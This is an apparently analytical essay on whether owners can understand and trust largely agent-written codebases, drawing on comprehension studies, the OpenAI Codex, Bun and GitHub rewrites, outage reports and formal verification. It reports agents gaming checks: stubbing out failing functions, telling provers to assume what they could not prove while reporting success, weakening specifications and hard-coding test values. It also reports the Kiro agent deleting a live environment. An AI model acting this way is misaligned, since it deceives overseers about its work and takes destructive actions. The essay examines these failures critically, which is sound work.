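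Explanations can also raise trust without improving judgement. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) compared an AI reviewer that gave its reasons beside the relevant lines of code with versions that explained less or not at all. The explanations seemed to affect how reliable people thought the AI was and whether they expected it to do better than a novice human reviewer. Those answers measure people's confidence in the AI, which is useful only if the AI is reliable.

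Asking the agent to explain the code did not reliably produce understanding in Balepur and colleagues' experiment either. The six students who did so averaged 64% on the questions, about the same as those who pasted the task's requirements into the prompt. Students who phrased their requests in programming terms, which required working out part of the solution first, averaged 74%.

An owner can learn more from an agent's explanation by asking for a way to test it. If the agent says that a line in the delivery module converts times to the courier's time zone, the owner could ask for an order time at which removing that line would change the delivery date. The owner could then predict the date with and without the line, and run the code both ways. A wrong prediction might mean that the owner misunderstood the code or that the explanation was false.

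### What developers say about reading and ownership

Practitioners disagree about whether they still need to read AI-written code. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) compared four practitioners' published accounts of working with agents. The accounts include both "I'm not shipping code I don't understand" and "These days I don't read much code anymore." Only one of the four wrote explicitly about building and maintaining their own understanding. The comparison can't show how common either habit is, because it covers only four people, all of whom publish their working methods.

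The interviews in *Beyond the Commit* (2026) suggest why people stop looking closely at AI-written code. One developer said that "if the code just works, then you just accept it." Others valued having written the code themselves, partly because people who know it well feel they can fix production failures faster. Developers interviewed about AI often use "ownership" to mean this feeling of authorship, whereas a company uses it to mean the duty to approve changes. A developer can therefore still be responsible for approving changes to code that no longer feels like their own.

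In one experiment, students who used ChatGPT felt less ownership of their code. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the 29 students who used it said 45% of the code they submitted was their own, on average, compared with 81% for the 26 who worked without AI. Eleven of the ChatGPT users would have named it as the main author or a co-author.

Surveys that ask about benefits get more positive answers. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 42 of 57 practitioners said that AI assistants had transformed how they develop software, and most users reported becoming more productive, mainly at generating and understanding code. By contrast, *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) tested people changing an existing codebase and found that Copilot improved their performance but not their comprehension. The best-performing participant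 passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Several participants said they had used Copilot to generate code, not to understand it, so the experiment doesn't rule out that developers would learn more by asking it the right questions.

People's ratings of their own understanding have some value. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, those who rated their understanding higher found errors faster. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood their handwritten and AI-assisted code equally well, and three said they understood the AI-assisted code better. Balepur and colleagues' students were more aware of the difference, and those who had used the agent reported understanding their code less well. So people seem to have some sense of how well they understand code they have just produced, but Kaufman and Murali's participants were much worse at judging whether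 an AI's statement about code was right.

Knowing about the gap in understanding does not make people close it. All of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. Yet ten admitted to checking the chatbot's code only superficially, and the recordings showed no obvious difference in how people tested generated code and their own. One interviewee described their approach as "tests pass, zap, done" and called the result a problem for their future self. Balepur and colleagues' students still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy. This may be sensible for someone who will never see the code again. An owner who must answer for a module for years has more to lose, but may face the same temptation with every change.

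### Whole teams over time

None of these studies measured a whole team's knowledge of a production codebase over time, which is what Storey's idea of cognitive debt is about. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) analysed what practitioners say about the problem and found that people notice gaps in their understanding when they have to change or explain the code. If so, a team that rarely has to do either could build up a large cognitive debt before anyone reports it.

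Individual scores can't be added up to measure how well a team understands its code. If nine of the shop's ten engineers know nothing about the delivery module but the tenth knows it well, the team can still oversee it. If all ten know most of the module but none understands how it handles public holidays, the team has a gap that an average score wouldn't reveal. The experiments also test people within an hour or two of writing a small program, when they remember it best, so they can't show how well an owner understands a module after approving hundreds of changes over a year.

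*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this kind of evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can test what people learn, but only in small groups. Companies' records of AI use cover far more people but show only the work those people did.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues' method could help fill the gap. They used a language model to write questions about each participant's code, and discarded only 120 of the 1,170 questions as trivial or unclear. A company could ask each module's owner similar questions every few months and compare the answers for modules written mostly by agents with those for modules written mostly by people. Storey recommends that at least one person on a team fully understand every AI-generated change before it ships. A team that adopted this rule could check whether it was following it by asking the same kind of questions just before a merge.

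## Case reports of codebases written almost entirely by agents

The best evidence on large codebases developed over months comes from published accounts by engineers who let agents write nearly all the code of a real product. These accounts describe what people checked and sometimes which bugs they missed. But the engineers are reporting on their own work, usually at companies that sell coding agents.

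### OpenAI's million lines

In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI created an empty repository and decided that people would write none of the code in it. Codex, the company's coding agent, wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and the tools for managing the repository. Three engineers directed Codex at first, and the team later grew to seven. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026), an account by a member of the team, reports that after five months the repository held about a million lines, from roughly 1,500 merged changes, and hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that building it took a tenth as long as writing it by hand would have.

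Human review was optional. An engineer described a task, and Codex wrote the change, reviewed its own work, requested reviews from other agents and revised the code until all the reviewers approved it. Codex often merged the change as well. Each engineer averaged 3.5 changes a day, so 1,500 changes took about 430 engineer-days. Reading a million lines at 500 an hour would have taken 250 of those days, not counting code that Codex later replaced. The engineers therefore probably read only a small part of the code closely.

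The engineers put much of their effort into letting Codex check the running product. For each change, Codex could start a separate copy of the app, click through it in a browser and read its logs and timings. An engineer could then set a measurable requirement, such as the service starting within 800 milliseconds. When given a bug report, Codex could record a video of the failure, fix the code and record a second video of the app working. A person can judge such a video without reading any code, though it shows only the case that Codex filmed.

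The team also relied on module boundaries more than most small teams do. It divided each business area into six layers, running from data types and configuration, through storage and services, to the user interface. Code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Code accesses widely needed functions, such as login, through a single interface. Linters, programs that check code against rules, reject any change that breaks these limits, and their error messages include repair instructions for Codex. Within the limits, Codex can write the code in any way. Lopopolo says companies usually put off an architecture this strict until they have hundreds of engineers, but agents need it from the start.

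A one-way rule prevents loops between layers. If each of the six layers may use all the layers below it, a change in one layer can affect another in at most 21 of the 36 ordered pairs (counting each layer paired with itself), compared with all 36 if the layers form a loop. An engineer can rely on that limit without reading the code, as long as the linters work. Codex wrote the linters too, so it would be sensible to test them by submitting changes that deliberately break the rules.

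The engineers had to write down much of what a team normally keeps in its members' heads, because Codex can't use a decision that people made in a chat thread. They first tried one long instruction file, but it took up room the model needed for the task, soon went out of date and was hard to check automatically. They replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans, decision logs and quality grades for each part of the product. Automatic checks look for broken links and outdated pages, and an agent searches for documents that no longer match the code.

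This is probably a better record of reasons than most human teams keep, and it would have helped the programmers who inherited Naur's compiler. But the team designed it for agents. Lopopolo doesn't report whether the engineers could explain the product's design without asking an agent.

Even with these rules, poor patterns spread through the code because Codex copied the patterns it found in the repository. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up by hand, but they couldn't keep pace with the agents. They then wrote down principles, such as using a shared function instead of writing another version of it, and had agents regularly look for violations and submit small repairs. Lopopolo says that a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute. In that time, a reviewer can see that a repair removed a duplicate function, but might not notice that the two versions differed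 for a reason.

The team also lets most changes merge with few required checks, reasoning that mistakes are easy to correct and waiting holds up too much work. Lopopolo acknowledges that this would be irresponsible in a project where agents produced less. Whether it is responsible also depends on the users. Employees trying out an internal product can wait a day for a fix, but hospital staff often can't.

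Lopopolo admits that nobody on the team knows whether the architecture of a fully agent-written system will stay coherent over years. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) of the consultancy Thoughtworks adds that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that agents can maintain code, and that the safeguards OpenAI described mostly protect the code's internal quality instead of checking that the product does what it should. The criticism of the safeguards goes slightly too far, since Codex did run and test the app. But Lopopolo gives no figures for bugs, outages or reverts, so readers can't tell how well that testing worked.

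Böckeler also questions whether older codebases could adopt these methods. Adding strict checks to a program that has never had them could produce more alerts than anyone can handle. OpenAI's team began with an empty repository and spent five months building its checks alongside the product, whereas most companies would have to start from code that already breaks the rules.

### Bun, a program that its author already knew

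Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version by hand in a year, in the programming language Zig. Zig programmers must write code to release memory that the program no longer needs, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many such mistakes. But Bun had grown to 535,496 lines, and Sumner thought that translating them into Rust would take three engineers about a year of doing nothing else.

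*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner had Claude translate Bun into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, at a cost of about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a version of Claude Fable 5 that wasn't yet public.

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned this into a guide, then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner read over the results.
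2. Claude translated three of the 1,448 files as a trial.
3. Up to 64 copies of Claude translated the rest. Two other copies reviewed each piece of work. They saw only the edited code and had instructions to look for reasons why it was wrong.
4. The agents repaired about 16,000 errors that the Rust compiler reported.
5. They worked through the failing tests until every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that Bun supports.

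When something went wrong, Sumner changed the agents' instructions instead of editing the code. For example, when asked to make the program compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments defending its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and the problem stopped within hours.

To show that the translation was correct, Sumner relied mainly on Bun's test suite, which makes over a million checks. The tests are written in TypeScript, so engineers could run the same ones on both versions. The agents didn't delete or skip any tests, and Sumner confirmed that the tests were running. Sumner also checked that the reviewing agents were catching discrepancies, and read "a lot of the code" beside the Zig original. Most of it still went unread, since the change added just over a million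 lines and someone reading 500 lines an hour around the clock for 11 days would have covered only 132,000.

By July 8, eight weeks after the merge, the team knew of 19 bugs that the translation from Zig to Rust had introduced, and had fixed them all. One came from a line in Bun's Zig code that added a file to a list and, in the same step, checked that the file had gone where it should. Claude translated the line into a kind of Rust check that the compiler removes from released versions, so those versions never added the file, and live page updates stopped working in some projects. The Zig and Rust lines look almost the same, so a reader comparing them could easily miss the difference. The bug also didn't appear in the builds that programmers use for debugging.

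The other bug would have been easier to spot by reading. Claude had set a limit to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a comment calling the number a placeholder. The lower limit cut the number of long filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects had more than that. The tests presumably included no project that large, but a person reading the file would probably have noticed the comment.

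The new version also fixed 128 bugs that still occur in the last Zig version. In one test, which builds the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 megabytes to 609. But the translation's net benefit can't be calculated by subtracting 19 from 128, because the 128 include repairs that the team made after the merge, and users may not have found all the new bugs. The old code may also have been easy to improve on. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, recalls that Sumner, when he joined the Zig community, took on problems he wasn't ready for, "leading to mediocre outcomes in terms of engineering". Kelley created Zig, the language that Bun abandoned, so he isn't a neutral judge either.

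Many people were soon running the translated code through Claude Code, which adopted it on June 17. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the program. In mid-July, Bun still offered the Rust version only as an early release. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't rule out memory mistakes, and the team plans to reduce that share. It has also added automatic tests that feed Bun unusual input around the clock. These tests have led to about 15 repairs, and a person reviewed each one.

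Sumner had Claude keep the structure of the Zig code so that anyone who understood the old version could follow the new one. In Naur's terms, the team kept its theory of the program, because the agents changed the language but not the design. So Bun is good evidence that people can direct the translation of a program they know well, even if they read only part of the result, but much weaker evidence about programs that nobody on the team understood beforehand.

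In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists what another team would need to repeat the rewrite: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether it will work. Some developers port code to a language they don't even know. Danjou moved a command-line tool from Python to Rust and titled the account "I shipped Rust, I can't write Rust". Such an owner can still know what the tool should do, but can't check a line like the one that broke Bun's page updates.

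### GitHub's rewrite, one component at a time

The Copilot runtime is the software that runs GitHub's coding agent and connects it to tools and AI models. In about three and a half months of 2026, GitHub rewrote it from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust, most of which agents wrote. Stephen Toub, an engineer at GitHub's parent company, Microsoft, led the work and described it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports Toub's estimate that the AI cost around $120,000 and the work took three weeks of Toub's time. Toub thought that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

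Sumner had replaced all of Bun at once, because an incremental rewrite needs temporary code to connect the old and new parts. GitHub's engineers accepted the need for temporary code and moved one component per change, with the old and new code working together. They kept merging into the version they released from, and published 135 releases along the way. If a release had a problem, they had only a few recently moved components to check. They could move components one at a time because the program had boundaries at which one component could be replaced without changing the others.

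According to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026), the team used automated tests and human review, and made 128 changes. The changes averaged more than 6,000 lines each, far above the size at which reviewers at Google used to comment most. GitHub credited "just one engineer and a team of agents" in its publicity, but Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the parts that connect the runtime to other programming languages. Jovanović also says that no human read all 800,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, Toub could have read about 60,000 lines, or 7.5% of the total, if he had spent the entire three weeks reading.

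A rewrite suits agents because engineers can compare the new program with the old one. Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss the old program's hidden behaviour, which some users will depend on, according to Hyrum's law. GitHub's 135 releases show that the team could keep delivering the product during the rewrite, but not how many releases contained new faults.

### Which projects get written up

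OpenAI sells Codex, Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, and GitHub sells Copilot, so each has a commercial interest in the tools it describes. The same is true of other accounts. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of an Amazon program that imitates the company's cloud services on a developer's own computer. Amazon also sells coding agents. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved one of its AI products from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

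Teams whose rewrites fail have less reason to write about them. Suppose 100 teams try a rewrite like Bun's and 20 succeed. If half of the successful teams write about it but only one in 40 of the others does, readers will see ten successes and two failures. They might conclude that such projects usually work, although four out of five failed.

This bias makes the published cases useless for estimating how often such projects succeed. One well-documented case is still enough to show that success is possible, and outsiders can download and inspect Bun. The admissions in these accounts deserve more trust than the boasts, because neither Lopopolo nor Sumner had a commercial reason to mention the lost Fridays or to publish a list of bugs.

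All these codebases are young, which is a harder limit to get around. OpenAI's was five months old when Lopopolo described it, and Sumner's account appeared eight weeks after the merge. By comparison, Naur's compiler took about ten years to become useless. Most of these projects are also tools for programmers, who notice and report faults better than most users do, and a fault in such a tool seldom injures anyone.

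### Outages and what companies say caused them

If agents' code fails in ways that these accounts leave out, some of the failures should show up as outages. The best-known reports concern Amazon. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a cloud service the previous December. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon confirmed that a tool that shows customers their cloud spending had been interrupted in one region of China. But it blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions and called this user error, not AI error.

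In March the newspaper reported that an internal Amazon note listed AI-assisted changes among the factors behind a series of incidents in the company's online shop. Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon's explanation for the December outage is only partly convincing. Better permissions would have prevented it, but so would a better decision by Kiro. Even by the newspaper's account, the agent made a mistake in operating a running system, and nobody has shown that a reviewer let faulty code through. Reading every line of the service's code would not have helped, but requiring a second person to approve the deletion might have. Amazon said it had since introduced peer review for access to live systems. The wiki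 incident supports OpenAI's decision to have agents look for outdated documents.

Other large outages have not been shown to involve AI-written code. In October 2025, a failure in the database service DynamoDB disrupted much of Amazon's cloud. Some people blamed AI, but Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, notes that the published cause was a race condition in an automated system for managing internet addresses, which erased DynamoDB's address.

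In November 2026 seven organizations had major outages within five days, and the US aviation regulator grounded all departures for over four hours. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft, whose email service was down for most of a day, said AI agents were not involved in its outage. Microsoft traced the outage to a fix it had released in July, which contained a bug that made servers lock up only under a certain kind of load.

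Woodruff concludes that all seven failures came from software that people had written and reviewed in the old way. The companies' statements don't establish that. The aviation regulator said only that it had no sign of an attack, and an engineer could have used AI to help write Microsoft's July repair even if agents played no part in the outage. But Woodruff is right that this outage shows how long a fault can go unnoticed. If a bug can stay hidden for over three months until the right load triggers it, some of the faults that agents introduced in the autumn of 2026 won't cause trouble until 2027.

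Companies could make this evidence much better by publishing, for each incident, whether AI wrote the change that caused it and whether a person had reviewed that change. They would also have to publish the same figures for all their changes. If AI writes 90% of a company's changes and causes 90% of its incidents, its changes are no more likely to cause an incident than people's. Without the figures for all changes, AI will look worse as it writes more of the code, simply because its share of incidents will grow with its share of changes. Companies also have their own reasons to describe a cause narrowly, and they can truthfully name a permission or a race condition without saying who or what wrote the code.

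### Whether an owner has to read the code

Two years ago Osmani advised programmers to review every line of AI-written code, but now thinks that some lines can go unread as long as each change gets some review and a person is responsible for the decision to release it. That person should ask whether this part of the system is sensitive and whether the available checks are adequate for it. Osmani adds that code that fails in production often looks fine to a reviewer, as did the line that broke Bun's page updates. At Anthropic, the share of changes that draw substantial review comments has risen from 16% to 54% since the company introduced its automated reviewer, so a change can get more scrutiny even if people read less of the code.

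Osmani doesn't defend companies that simply stop reading their code. In a September 2026 post seen by more than eight million people, an engineer at a large company described spending the working day pressing enter on code that nobody read. Osmani thinks this happens when a company stops reading code before it has built anything to replace that reading.

Ewerlöf argued that people can't delegate understanding to AI, because they need it to work out why a system behaves as it does and to repair the system when the AI fails. He also suspects that people who don't read the output are more confident in it than those who do. Agents improve their code by trying again until the errors go away, and Ewerlöf warns that this can mean hiding an error instead of solving it. Claude did that on Bun when it replaced functions with empty stand-ins, and Sumner stopped it because somebody was watching the output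 closely enough to notice.

Ewerlöf thinks that how much understanding is enough depends on more than the industry. A small fault does more damage when a program has many users or when other systems depend on it closely. It does less damage when engineers can contain the failure and have the data to find it quickly. Osmani would accept most of this, since how hard a failure is to undo is central to his argument too.

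They still disagree about how much code an owner can leave unread, and the case reports support each of them in part. Sumner left most of the new code unread and still understood the program, so ownership doesn't require reading every line. But Sumner had written the original, and that knowledge made it possible to choose what to read and to recognize when the agents were cheating. The owner Osmani describes also has to choose what to read in every change, and can't tell which parts are sensitive without already understanding the system to some degree.

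OpenAI's codebase is a harder test of this because it had no human-written original to learn from. Its engineers chose the layers and the rules, so they may know the overall design well but little about how most modules work. That would be enough to judge whether a change belongs in a given layer. But if a module failed in a way that Codex couldn't explain, an engineer might have to figure out how the module works during the outage.

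## Tests, specifications and proofs in place of reading

Engineers who leave most of their code unread need some other reason to trust it. One proposal is for people to check only each module's specification, a precise statement of what the code must do, and for machines to check the code. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) argues that the machine check should be a mathematical proof. Leo de Moura is the chief architect of Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, so he has a stake in the idea. Some companies already rely on tests instead of reading code. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) describes a team at the security software company StrongDM in which nobody writes or reviews code. The engineers write specifications, choose test scenarios and watch the scores.

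### One function, checked three ways

Suppose the online shop needs a function that sorts a list of numbers in ascending order. An ordinary test runs it on an input that someone chose, such as 3, 1, 3, and checks that it returns 1, 3, 3. This reveals little about any other list, because an agent could pass the test with code that always returns 1, 3, 3.

A property test of a sorting function generates random lists, often thousands of them, and checks each output against a general rule, for example that no number is smaller than the one before it. This catches many faults that nobody thought of, but it can miss rare ones. If a fault affects one random list in a million, a test with a thousand lists has about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

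A proof covers every possible list. Suppose the function takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into the right place in a new list. The new list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Someone then proves that inserting a number into an ordered list always leaves it in order, so the list is in order after any number of insertions. A program called a proof checker confirms each step, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an agent wrote the proof.

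But that rule requires only that the output be in order. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an agent could prove this in a line or two. The property test would also pass, because it checks the same rule. The rule should also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

| Output for the input 3, 1, 3 | In order | Same items, same number of times |
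|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Empty list | Yes | No |
| 1, 3 | Yes | No |
| 3, 1, 3 | No | Yes |

A proof checker can't detect that a clause is missing, because nothing is logically wrong with the shorter rule. Spotting the omission takes someone who knows what sorting is for. Even both clauses may not be enough. If the shop sorts orders by delivery date, the warehouse may rely on orders for the same day staying in the sequence customers placed them, which neither clause ensures. The clauses also allow a function that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order, even though 20 orders have 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

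Such gaps occur in practice. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) inspected a sample of the specifications they had assembled to test AI models and found that a handful had trivial solutions.

### What a proof takes for granted

The best-known proof about a working operating system is the one for seL4, a small kernel. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, and the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. People wrote the proof by hand in about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, a proof language, or about 27 for each line of verified code. The whole project, including design and new tools, took about 25 person-years. The proof was too large for anyone on the team to keep in their head, but a machine could check all of it.

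The proof of the seL4 kernel, finished in 2009, shows that the C code always behaves as a more abstract specification allows. It assumed that the compiler, hardware, assembly code and start-up code worked correctly. Trustworthy Systems later extended the proof to the compiled program, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. The group warns that people may still expect things of the kernel that no proved property covers. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that a complete list of assumptions greatly reduces the work of deciding whether to trust a system, because people can examine a few small pieces instead of thousands of lines of code.

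In a newer example, from early 2026, agents with little human guidance rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original, for any file under a gigabyte. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked the program with 105 million test inputs after the proofs were removed. Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. A 156-byte file that listed its contents as several exabytes of data made the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and every Lean proof assumes is correct.

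Even so, the proof would help an engineer diagnose a failure. If the verified code appeared to lose data, the engineer could start by checking the assumptions and the unverified parts instead of reading the compression algorithm.

The zlib theorem has a gap like the one in the sorting rule. A compressor and decompressor that both returned every file unchanged would satisfy it. The Lean version does compress files, but the evidence for that includes its passing zlib's existing tests.

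### Programs that AI has verified

Few teams could put 25 person-years into proving 7,500 lines of code correct, so the proposal depends on AI writing the proofs. In 2025, Bursuc and colleagues gave off-the-shelf models specifications, mostly for single functions, and asked them to write code and prove that it met the specification. Their collection contains 12,504 specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of those in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a version of Rust with proofs) and 27% in Lean. The tasks were not identical across languages, and Dafny finds much of each proof automatically, whereas Lean needs more of it written out.

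Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 Lean projects, each with several modules, and 2,705 specifications to meet. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications, but it met every specification in only 27 of the 43 projects. Specifications that mentioned another module were hardly more difficult than the others. The difficult ones needed long chains of supporting results, or a fact about the whole project that the agent never found. Each run was limited to 90 minutes, and there are now stronger models than GPT-5.5.

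Better methods also help. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that develops code and proof together and learns from failed attempts. It met all seven specifications for databases spread over several machines, while ordinary coding agents met two. The system took an average of 6.8 hours and $106 per specification.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports a much larger body of working software, 77,700 lines of security code in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada designed for proof. Agents wrote most of it under Philipp's supervision. For most of the code, the proofs show only that it can't fail in certain ways while running, such as by reading past the end of a list. A few components, including some standard encryption functions, also have proofs that they compute the right result. In a single comparison, Philipp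 spent about six hours supervising the agents' version of one encryption scheme, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks to write a comparable version.

The most thorough of these proofs is about xv6, a small operating system that people wrote for teaching. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) had Claude Code write a proof about the kernel and several programs that run on it.

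| | seL4 | xv6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel code verified | 7,500 lines | 6,657 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines of Isabelle | 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a fifth of them generated by simpler tools |
| Author of the proof | People | AI agents, directed by people |
| Time | About 25 person-years, including writing the kernel | 102 days |

The table shows that a kernel-sized proof no longer needs decades of human labour. It doesn't measure how much faster AI is, because the two projects proved different things and xv6's researchers could build on years of earlier work. The xv6 work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and its programs, some of which could crash the kernel.

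One of those bugs arose from the interaction of two parts of the kernel, so someone reading one part at a time could easily miss it. Two routines wrote to the same console device. Agents proved each routine correct on its own, but the two proofs could not be combined because each assumed that its routine had sole control of the device. In the real kernel, the two routines could overflow the device's buffer if they wrote at the same time.

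### How agents get past the checks

Most teams still rely on tests, as Sumner did for the Bun rewrite and Meta does for part of RADAR's automatic checks. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests can miss. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 500 real programming tasks, and 85.0% of its solutions passed tests that it had not seen. Other AI systems then searched for inputs on which those solutions behaved differently from the known correct ones. Only 58.2% of the 500 solutions passed both the tests and this search. The other 26.8% that had passed the tests, nearly a third of the passing solutions, failed the search. Some of the differences may concern behaviour that the request left open. The model can't have fitted its code to tests it never saw, so the differences went undetected because the tests were incomplete.

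If an agent can see the tests, it may also write code that does little more than pass them. De Moura says, for example, that a 100,000-line C compiler Anthropic built with parallel agents contains fixed values put there to satisfy its test suite.

De Moura concludes that "a proof cannot be gamed", but this holds only if the agent can't change what it has to prove. When one of Philipp's agents failed to prove parts of an encryption scheme, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp caught and banned this, but the agent later began marking code as exempt from proof. Some of the agents working on xv6 weakened specifications to make their proofs easier. One altered the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption, which hid a bug it had not noticed.

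Automated checks can block much of this. Ye and colleagues' grader copies only the agent's own work into a fresh project and rejects any proof that relies on an unapproved assumption. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) describes a system that generates database code and keeps the required theorem where the agent can't edit it. Tests are harder to protect this way, because code can pass every fixed test without any tampering and still be wrong on other inputs.

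Protecting the tests doesn't help if the same agent wrote both the code and the tests and misunderstood the task both times. Philipp's agents produced a version of SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers securely, that swapped two fields when calculating encryption keys. Every proof passed, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening exchange with another computer seemed to work too. The mistake appeared only when the program sent its first encrypted message to OpenSSH, an independently written version. Testing the program only against a second copy of itself would have missed the mistake, because both copies would have swapped the fields.

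Independent tests can therefore catch mistakes that a proof misses. These tests can come from a published standard, other software or someone who knows what users need. But neither tests nor proofs cover a requirement that nobody has thought of. Such requirements are likely under Hyrum's law, and the warehouse's reliance on the sequence of same-day orders is an example.

### How much is left to read

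An agent could write the specification as well, to save effort, but Ma and colleagues tried this and found no benefit. When the model wrote a formal specification and checked its code against it, it solved between 83.8% and 85.6% of the tasks, depending on the proof language, compared with 85.0% without a specification. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it solved about 95%. Only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit. Those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour, like the incomplete sorting rule.

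This is good evidence that a correct specification is valuable and that agents can't yet be relied on to write one. But it probably overstates what a person would achieve by writing a specification first, because the supplied specifications came from a process that had access to the correct solution. They revealed which functions needed to change, and that information alone raised the success rate to 88.2%.

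*A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) disputes that specifications are simpler than the code they describe. The objection fails for sorting, which two clauses can specify however complicated the algorithm is. It is much stronger for the shop's delivery module, where each courier, island and public holiday may have its own rule and a complete specification would have to list them all. De Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one, but for delivery dates the slow program might be nearly as long as the fast one.

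Figures from the xv6 project support both sides of this dispute. The specifications of its individual functions run to 85,030 lines, about 13 times the length of the kernel. But people don't have to read them to trust the final theorem, because the proof checker confirms that the specifications fit together and support it. The theorem depends on 4,627 lines of definitions and a 21,212-line model of the processor, most of which came from the organization that maintains the processor's design. At 500 lines an hour, someone could read the definitions in about nine hours and the kernel in about 13.

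Reading the definitions instead of the code saves little effort for a single version, but it saves much more as the code changes. After each edit to the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours. As long as the theorem stayed the same, nobody had to read its definitions again. An owner could therefore accept any number of fixes and speed improvements without further reading, though a new feature would usually require a new specification. This addresses the main weakness of dividing code into modules, which is that the total reading still grows with the number of changes.

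However, the xv6 theorem covers much less than a user would want. If someone types a command to print "hello world", the theorem allows only those words or certain error messages to appear. It doesn't require anything to appear, so a computer that never printed anything would satisfy it, just as an empty list satisfies the incomplete sorting rule. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ruled this out by running xv6 and looking at the screen. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program leaking data to another.

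Their experience with crashes shows how easily people can miss a faulty specification. They wanted to prove that files survive a power failure. For a time, the theorem assumed that the computer restarted with a brand-new disk instead of the one the failure had left behind, which made the result meaningless. An agent had recorded the problem in its design notes, but the researchers had not read that document in full. By the end, the project had 165,505 lines of design notes. The researchers learned of the problem only when they asked an agent to archive the finished projects and it replied that this one wasn't finished.

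The researchers still had to understand the kernel well. Without guidance, the agents specified the file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks, and the specifications became too long and fragile to use. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made the agents define files and directories first and then reason about those. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. A team working this way would probably keep much of what Naur called the theory of the program, but it would save less human effort than the phrase "machines check the code" suggests.

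For ordinary business software, O'Reilly's *the right amount of spec for agentic development* recommends a partial specification, with enough structure and examples to make the intention clear and enough automatic checks that reviewers don't have to guess. This is more realistic for the shop, which could prove that no payment goes through twice, test the delivery rules on cases the courier has confirmed, and have a person look at the checkout page.

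### Why people don't read what compilers produce

Few programmers read the machine instructions that a compiler produces before running them. If people came to trust agents as they trust compilers, they might read only their own requests, not the code that the agents write.

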